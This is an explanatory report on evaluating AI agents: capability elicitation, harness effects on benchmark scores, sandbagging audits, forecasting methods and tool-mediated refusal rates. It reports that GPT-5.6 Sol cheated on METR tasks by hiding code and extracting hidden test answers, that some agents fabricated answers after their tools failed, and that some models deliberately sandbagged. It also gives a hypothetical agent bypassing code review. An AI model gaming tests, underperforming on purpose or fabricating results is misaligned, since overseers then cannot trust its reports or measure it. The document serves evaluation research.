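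At turn 40, Ye saved each session and continued it in three ways: the same group of tools kept working, an earlier group started working again, or a group that had never worked took over. Because the three continuations of a session shared the same history, differences between them reflect the change in which tools worked. The table gives the share of turns in which the agent completed the task, averaged over 16 sessions per model.

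| Model | No change | Earlier group returns | New group takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 did well largely because it kept calling several groups at once. After the working group changed, only a quarter of its calls went to the new one. Calling extra groups is harmless when the tools look up free times, but it could do damage if each call placed an order or changed a file. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly after such a change and completed 99% of turns, though Ye ran it only six times.

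Some failures resembled those of the supervised 7B agent. In one session, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept using a group that had stopped working many turns earlier and never tried another. It noted "All failed", took a meeting time from a tool meant for comparing time zones, and drafted the invitation anyway.

Clearer failure messages did not help much. Ye repeated one sequence of changes with messages that described the tool as temporarily unavailable but named no alternative. The score was the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5's score went from 0.06 to 0.05 and DeepSeek's stayed at about 0.35, although these repeats used only four or five sessions per model. An instruction to reuse whatever had just worked and switch after a failure helped these two models much more. GPT-5.5's average score across sequences rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's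 nearly doubled to 0.74. The two weaker models barely improved. A forecast for one system prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and tools.

### A trained habit in a new kind of task

An agent may also learn a good general habit and then fail to use it when the task looks different. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested this with a choice about when to spend a limited budget. In the simplest version, an agent sees 60 coloured balls one at a time and may choose three colours to keep. Each choice earns a point for the current ball and every later ball of that colour. Because the agent doesn't know which colours are common, it does better in these tests if it waits for a colour to recur before choosing it.

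Other versions replace colours with types of maths problem. In the first of these, the agent only has to claim a type. In the next, it must also supply code with each claim, and in the last, it must write and run scripts that solve the problems. The sequence of types is the same in every version. Wang and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on the ball game alone. The table shows the share of its choices that each model made the first time it saw a type, so a lower figure means more waiting.

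| Version | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls | 74% | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Same game with coins, arrows or potions | 65% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Maths problems, claim only | 62% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Maths problems, code required | 76% | 67% | 92% | 39% |
| Maths problems, working scripts | 91% | 95% | 99% | 100% |

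Qwen's new habit persisted when the wording changed but disappeared when maths problems replaced the objects. The measurements for Qwen are imprecise because it failed to make a valid choice in 15–18% of turns in the claim-only version and in far more when it had to write code. The test could have missed a moderate effect of the training in the claim-only version, but it would have shown an effect as large as the one in the ball game.

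Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special training for the game, also waited when they only had to claim a type of maths problem. But both stopped waiting once they had to build working scripts, as did Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. A forecast for Opus 4.8's script-writing based on its behaviour in the ball game would have been 4%, but the observed figure was 99%. Wang and Xu suspect that the cause is training on unrelated coding problems, where a script written for one problem has no value for the next.

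Choosing early is not necessarily a mistake. Waiting earned about 43 points per sequence and choosing at first sight about 35, because the designers gave three types most of the occurrences and made sure that a rare type appeared near the start. The agents did not know this. If all possible mixtures of types had been equally likely, waiting would have earned 37.0 points and choosing early 36.7. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the agents were inconsistent between tasks than that they judged badly when writing scripts. The two GPT models ran without extended reasoning in every version, and more reasoning might have made them more consistent.

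### From a small model to frontier agents

The percentages from the 7B experiment are not reliable estimates for frontier agents. Lv and colleagues trained their agents on 12 tools and one kind of task until accuracy stopped improving, which encourages memorisation. Developers train general-purpose agents on far more varied tools and tasks, so those agents probably depend less on particular names. Many developers also combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so neither of the two agents in the experiment closely resembles theirs.

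The simulated tool responses are a smaller concern, because Lv and colleagues found the same patterns after replacing the simulated distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the map company Amap and retraining both agents. They replaced only one tool, though, and the tasks remained simple.

Stronger models can also fail in toy environments. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models in a grid game with hidden rules, where the environment and the reliability of the agent's actions changed during play. The best success rate was 50% on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest. Gemini 3 Pro led on those two grids and Gemini 3 Flash on the middle one. But with 50 games per grid, the standard error of each rate is about 7 percentage points, so the changes in ranking may be due to chance. The game also combines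 change with noise and missing information, and the tests that isolated each factor used only five games per condition.

The kinds of failure carry over better than their rates. In both Lv and colleagues' sandbox and Ye's sessions, agents continued after a tool had failed and gave an unsupported answer in place of the missing result. In both studies, explicit guidance, whether an error message or a standing instruction, greatly helped some agents and barely helped others. These similarities help an evaluator decide what to vary, but the evaluator has to measure the rates on the agent in question. For the coding agent, this would mean making the checks return nothing in a copy of the repository and counting how often the agent merges anyway.

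## Capability elicitation, or finding out the most an agent can do

When an agent does badly in a test, the model may lack the ability, or the harness may be limiting its performance. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, published an example of the second case. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

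### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each completed level is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

up to a cap, where the human figure is a median for people playing the game for the first time. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person earns 25% for that level, and later levels count for more than early ones. A score of 62.7% can therefore reflect slow solutions as well as unsolved levels.

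The two harnesses differ in what information they keep as the model works. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it kept only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations. It kept Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarised the conversation history when that grew too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

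OpenAI had complained about this difference in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored poorly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed the same pattern.

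The two headline scores for Astra also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness raised Astra's score by 35.9 points. Astra also scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize's policy is to run each evaluation only once, so the small differences within the right-hand column may be due to chance.

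The Standard score is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. The Standard score is also more relevant to products whose harness discards the model's reasoning. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, since OpenAI says both products retain reasoning and use compaction.

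Neither score predicts much about other kinds of work. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most real tasks. The Next Web reports that Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, though Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, less than half of Astra's Standard score. Opus 5 could also do better than 30.2%, because it cleared every level when it ran in a harness from Nvidia.

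### The procedure

Capability elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which describes a checklist from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power.

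Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to know whether the agent could merge a change without human review if it tried. Its evaluators first fix a set of tasks, perhaps 100 copies of the repository with different access controls, and record the agent's baseline performance with its ordinary harness. UK AISI also recommends a pilot study and precautions against data leakage, which would occur if information about the test tasks influenced the improvements.

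In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, tells evaluators to prevent leakage by improving the agent on a development set of tasks and then scoring it on a separate test set. A gain on some tasks is weak evidence of a gain on others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built with only a few of the games available to them. It raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another.

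On the development tasks, evaluators try whatever might improve the agent's performance. UK AISI's suggestions include prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, and several copies of the model that criticise each other's work. How much evaluators should try depends on whose use they want to forecast, because a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power can get more from a model than a casual user.

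Evaluators also vary the number of attempts. If an agent has a 5% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But an average of 5% could also mean that the agent always succeeds on one task in twenty and never on the rest, in which case it still solves only 5% of the tasks when given 20 attempts at each. Evaluators can't calculate the effect of extra attempts from the average, so they have to run them.

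Limiting the length of each attempt can also hide what an agent can do. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the median person. This barely changes the score, since such a slow solution would earn at most 4% for the level, but it leaves unknown whether the agent could have solved the level with more actions.

If evaluators can train the model, they may fine-tune it on examples of the task. They may also ask for a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model can do the task. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, and the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Counting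 a run that exploited the scoring as a failure may underestimate the agent's skill, while counting it as a success may overestimate it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.

Next, the evaluators read the failed runs to find spurious failures, which are those caused by an avoidable obstacle. If a run ended because the test server timed out, the evaluators should repair the server and repeat the run. But if the agent read the access rules and misunderstood them, the failure counts. In the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (AXRP, 2024), Barnes, of METR, describes removing all the spurious failures on the development tasks before running the test tasks. METR warns that evaluators will underestimate the agent if they miss a fixable failure and overestimate it if they excuse a real one. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the whole procedure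 within a month.

### A margin for later improvements

Even a thorough test measures only what the evaluators could get the agent to do at the time, so METR's example protocol adds a safety margin. The developer or outsiders may improve the agent before the next evaluation, particularly if outsiders steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network (METR, 2024).

To estimate how large the margin should be, METR measured how much agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had gained from OpenAI's later training and from METR's own elicitation. METR acknowledges that the estimates are rough. The test tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too well, which would exaggerate the gains, but people with access to the weights could probably have improved the agents much more.

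Margins based on those agents would be hard to defend today. If someone had doubled Sol's 13.3% score on the public games to be safe, the resulting ceiling of 26.6% would have been almost 12 points below the score OpenAI reached by changing two settings. The gain from elicitation can vary widely between models and tasks, so a margin needs evidence from recent agents on similar work.

### Testing elicitation on models with hidden skills

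Evaluators normally don't know a model's true maximum, so they can't tell how close they came to it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding skills on purpose. They trained a model to give strong answers when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong answers without the password. The model's score with the password was the known maximum, so any shortfall was the error of the elicitation method.

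The main experiments tested models with about seven billion parameters on writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs in code and answering multiple-choice questions. Recovery depended on the method.

| Method | Recovery of the hidden skill |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | One was often enough to recover most of the skill; multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred |
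| Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model | Better than the weaker model, but often far below the maximum however many there were |
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations from one subject or difficulty level | Usually as good as demonstrations from the full range, with some exceptions in multiple choice |
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | Most of the skill in coding and explaining bugs, but much less in maths |

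Explaining bugs was a partial exception to the first row, because fine-tuning on the reference explanations never raised the model's score to the level it reached with the password.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that the model already sometimes produces. In maths, the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely reached a correct answer, so there was little to reward. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked models into producing random text, reinforcement learning recovered none of their hidden ability.

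These locks may also have been easier to undo than a naturally hidden skill would be, because the researchers added them to finished models by fine-tuning. In a toy experiment with very small models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to remove. The researchers also made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompts, so the experiments are a poor test of elicitation by prompting alone.

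### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. It is a particular danger for capability evaluations, because a model that hides a dangerous skill may reach users with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by UK AISI, tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models, and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models were password-locked. One underperformed on many tasks, and the other only in security exercises that required tools. The other three models were honest, but the first team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, to cause false alarms.

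The evaluators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only the model that underperformed broadly was fit for release. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly.

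Training was more effective than this score suggests. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The evaluators ran out of time to try this on the security exercises, and Taylor and colleagues confirmed only after the game that it worked there too.

Training sometimes improved honest models too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. The model that hid its security skills gained 35 points from training, although its password had raised its score by only 13. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything, or show how much it hid.

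This makes training an unreliable way to detect sandbagging, but this unreliability matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know the most the model can do. A forecast of what the model could do with better preparation should count the improvement whether the model had been hiding the skill or using it badly. Noughts and crosses is an exception, because a model that has memorised one sequence of moves would probably lose to a different opponent.

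The demonstrations also have to match the task. When a model hid a skill selectively, neither training it on other tasks nor training it not to refuse reliably recovered the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that demonstrations from outside the locked domain did little to recover the skill. Evaluators who lack a correct example of the dangerous task may therefore miss the ability they are looking for.

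Taylor and colleagues caution that their results do not give a general detection rate, because they had only ten models, including those from a practice game, and one team of evaluators. A model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might also resist training in ways that a password-locked model doesn't. More recently, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) proposes other interventions inside the network, but acknowledges that anyone with the access to the weights needed to apply them could already elicit the hidden skill by fine-tuning. It also warns that a bad actor could use its findings to train models that resist those interventions.

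### What a maximum can rule out

One objection to all this work is that an elicited maximum is weak evidence of how an agent ordinarily behaves. Evaluators tell the agent to try, remove its refusals and give it many attempts. If the coding agent then gets past human review in 60% of the test repositories, it may still never attempt this in a year of normal use, so 60% could overestimate the actual rate by almost 60 percentage points.

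The reply is that a maximum is a ceiling on what a new setting could bring out. A successful bypass requires the agent both to try and to succeed, so

rate of bypasses ≤ share of tasks in which the agent tries × highest success rate when it tries.

If the best elicited success rate is 2%, the rate of bypasses can't exceed 2%, even if a new prompt leads the agent to try in every task. This ceiling becomes less useful as agents improve. At 60%, it is too high to be reassuring, and the company needs evidence about how often the agent tries. Researchers look for this evidence with auditor agents, which set up situations that tempt another agent to misbehave.

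The bound fails if the evaluators did not reach the real maximum. Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 understated its limit by more than 35 points on the day the score appeared. Fine-tuning can fall short too. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests that a model might do better with inhuman strategies of its own than by imitating human demonstrations, or that evaluators might not have enough examples for the training to work. It describes such mundane problems as more worrying than "gradient hacking", in which a model strategically interferes with its own training. The password experiments support part of this concern, since training on demonstrations from a weaker model often left performance far below the maximum. Evaluators will face this problem more often as models overtake the people who write the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning doesn't need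 demonstrations, but someone must be able to recognise a good answer, and the model must produce one at least occasionally.

The bound can also fail when the test measured the agent's maximum accurately but the real task is easier. Suppose the live repository has an administrator's key in an old configuration file, and the evaluators' copies did not. An agent that finds the key can merge any change with no more skill than it showed in testing. The 2% ceiling applies only to repositories at least as well protected as the copies.

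## Predicting success on tasks that were never run

Evaluators can measure an agent's abilities only on the tasks they run, however thoroughly they elicit those abilities. To predict how the agent will do on other tasks, they have to judge how closely those tasks resemble the ones they ran. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) made this resemblance measurable by rating every task on the same scales. They tested the method on language models that answered written questions without tools, so its accuracy for agents is still an open question.

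### Rating what a task demands

The method starts with 18 scales, each of which describes something that can make a question hard.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General capabilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
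| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences; applied sciences |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality, or how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere; volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need |

A written rubric defines the levels of each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 for very high demand. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might score 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to solve a question with each step up a scale, though Zhou and colleagues have not calibrated the levels on human test-takers. They also rate how hard the right answer is to guess, for a total of 19 ratings per question.

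GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

Next, the researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on all the questions. To find a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions on which no other demand exceeded the demand on that scale, plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower this average to below 40%, but the ability would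 stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

A model's profile consists of its abilities on all 18 scales. Comparing that profile with a benchmark's demands can explain scores that otherwise look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that typically demand level 2 or less on those scales, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, which demands about level 4 and sometimes level 5. Knowing only that both benchmarks test mathematical reasoning would not have been enough to predict this difference.

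### A prediction with invented numbers

Suppose the coding agent has the abilities in the table below, and the company wants to predict whether it will succeed at two tasks that nobody has run. One is to fix a sorting bug. The other is to find which of forty configuration files overrides a setting.

| Scale | Agent's ability | Demand of the sorting bug | Demand of the file search |
|---|---|---|---|
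| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 3 | 2 |
| Formal sciences | 4.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attention and scanning | 3.2 | 1 | 4 |

A simple rule is to find the scale on which the agent has the least to spare, call the difference between ability and demand m, and calculate

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5m)).

For the sorting bug, m is 4.0 − 3 = 1.0, which gives an 82% chance of success. For the file search, m is 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, which gives 23%. If the company has ten tasks of each kind, it should expect about 10.5 successes out of 20. A forecast based on the agent's average score in its trial would have been the same for both kinds.

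The abilities, the demands and the rule are all invented. In their main tests, Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest for each model instead of fixing a rule in advance. The forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it learns from the model's past results how the 19 ratings relate to success. It works directly from the ratings and results, so the ability profile helps people understand a forecast but is not an input to it.

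### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues tested the forecasts on new questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and finally whole benchmarks withheld from training. They compared the forests with two alternatives that worked from the wording of the question. One was a random forest given a numerical summary of the words, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

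The first number in each cell below is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between the forecast success rate and the actual one. Both are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

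| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.747 (3.7) |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.480 (11.4) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (4.3) | 0.788 (7.5) | 0.692 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did. The ratings were clearly better on new benchmarks, where the forecasts based on a summary of the words became useless. For Llama-3.1-405B, those forecasts had an AUROC of 0.389, so they tended to give questions it failed a higher chance of success than questions it got right. Using a model's average score as the forecast for every question always gives an AUROC of 0.5.

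The small calibration errors can hide large errors on individual tasks. The measure groups questions by their forecast, so forecasts that are 20 points too high on one task can cancel out forecasts that are 20 points too low on another. A company with an unusual mix of tasks could see an error much larger than 3.7 points.

The forecasts also deteriorated more for reasoning models, which resemble today's agents more closely than older models do. In the preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that the AUROC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1. They suspect that the questions included too few that o1 found hard. If so, harder questions could restore some of the accuracy, but developers would have to keep adding them as models improve.

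The choice of questions also matters for agents. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with lengthy answers or several valid ones, then removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two automatic graders didn't clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. Much of a coding agent's work would fail those criteria. Some of the demands of that work also appear only during the run. A bug report might rate low on the scale for knowing what one doesn't know, but if the repository's checks then return an empty reply, the agent has to notice that it has learned nothing. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for agents and for propensities. So far, *Scales++* (2025) has used 16 of the existing scales for a different purpose, choosing small subsets of benchmarks that are cheaper to run.

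### Forecasting from task length alone

The volume scale is based on how long a competent person would need. METR's time horizon uses human time as its only measure of difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original measurement, which used software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. Human professionals attempted most of the tasks to establish their length, and METR ran each model eight times. It then fitted a logistic curve, which for tasks that can't be guessed has the form

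probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t))),

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the model's horizon and β is how strongly length affects success. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6, which means that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 77% chance of succeeding on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. The model is expected to fail half of one-hour tasks and more than half of longer ones, so a one-hour horizon does not mean it can reliably do an hour's work.

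The shape of the curve is uncertain. If errors compound at a constant rate per step, success should fall exponentially with task length, a point METR credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. An exponential curve with the same one-hour horizon gives 84% at 15 minutes and only 6% at four hours. The two curves meet at the horizon and differ most on long tasks, which are the most expensive to test.

### From software to other kinds of work

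In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks to see whether its software results were typical. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, competition maths and programming. METR estimated that their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and applications.

A forecaster who ignored the difference between domains would make a large error. If a model had a 100-minute horizon in software and a two-minute horizon in computer use, the software horizon and the usual slope would give a predicted success rate of 97% on two-minute computer-use tasks, but the actual rate would be 50%. The gap between domains is approximate because METR had only overall scores for some benchmarks and had to assume the slope. Some of the gap may also reflect poor tools, since the creators of one computer-use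 benchmark traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

For some tasks, length barely predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about an hour of film may need no more steps than a question about a minute. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success did not correlate significantly with the price of the job, a plausible proxy for difficulty.

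METR expects real work to be harder for models than benchmarks in the same field, because benchmark tasks are easy to run and score and therefore easy to train on. It doesn't know how large the difference is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the horizon to the work of a new hire or an outside contractor, who lacks an established employee's background knowledge. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a coding agent can do what its human colleagues do in a day. Those colleagues may already know why an odd-looking file exists, for example, which a contractor would have to find out.

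Even within software, recent horizon estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If β is 0.6, the model's chance of completing a five-hour task could be between 29% and 77%. The intervals have widened because the strongest models now complete most of the tasks. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the horizon estimates.

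The rate at which horizons grow has been more stable than their length. Horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as those in software. After revising its tasks and testing software, METR (2026) again found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, although it reused the old estimates for the earliest models. This stability helps in estimating how quickly agents are improving at a kind of work, but predicting their success still requires a starting point measured on that work.

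### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR obtained three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

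The last column below uses the usual slope of 0.6 to forecast success on a 16-hour task. METR did not publish these forecasts, and Sol's slope may differ.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Forecast for a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 43% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 78% |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 92% |

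Suppose an agent cheats in 30 of 100 runs and honestly completes 42 of the other 70. Its success rate is 42% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluators discard the runs with cheating, and 72% if cheating counts as success. If the agent could not cheat, its rate could be from 42% to 72%, depending on how many of the 30 tasks it could complete honestly. Discarding the runs leaves an easier set of tasks if the agent cheats mainly on hard ones, and in Sol's case it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. To find the honest success rate, evaluators would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

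How the company should count a coding agent's run that games the automatic checks depends on what it wants to predict. The run is a failure if the company wants to predict how often the agent produces working repairs, but a success if it wants to predict how often changes pass the checks. The difference between the two rates is the share of runs that pass without a working repair. Both rates could shift in the live repository, where the loopholes are different. METR also believes that its harness's prompts and the wording of its tasks affect how often models cheat, so the rate of cheating in its tests may not carry over to the live repository.

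METR does not consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend.

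### Forecasting agents that don't exist yet

Researchers can also use trends to forecast the scores of future agents. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to do this. The method they chose first fits a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, a score based on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. It then fits an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score.

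To check the method, the researchers fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six question-and-answer benchmarks. For the leading models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a forecast made directly from the release date. Some of these predictions were for only two months ahead. The researchers then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026, almost a year ahead.

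| Benchmark | Simple harness | Best public results |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about six points below the forecast for the best results and within the typical error of the earlier checks. However, one score on one benchmark is weak support for the method.

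The large gap between the two SWE-bench forecasts comes mainly from the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts could be too low because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before the shift to extended reasoning.

Their forecasts of when agents would reach a given score were much less certain. They expected agents to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

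## Safe behaviour in chats and graded tasks, and whether it carries over

A forecast that an agent can complete a task does not show whether it will refuse a harmful one. Much of the evidence on refusals comes from chat, where a model refuses by writing that it won't help. To refuse, a model with tools must also refrain from making the harmful tool call.

### Refusals in chat and with tools

Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared how chat models and browser agents built on the same models responded to harmful requests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as early evidence that models refuse less when they can act. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, also reported that, without any added attack, models refused similar tasks more often in chat. It suggested that developers had trained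 models to refuse mainly in chat.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight more recent open models on requests from *AgentHarm*, changing only the instructions around each request. First, the model answered in plain chat. Next, they gave it a system prompt written for an agent but no tools. Then they showed it the relevant tools but told it to reply in words. Finally, they told it to carry out the request with a tool. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

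| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible | Told to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
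| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |

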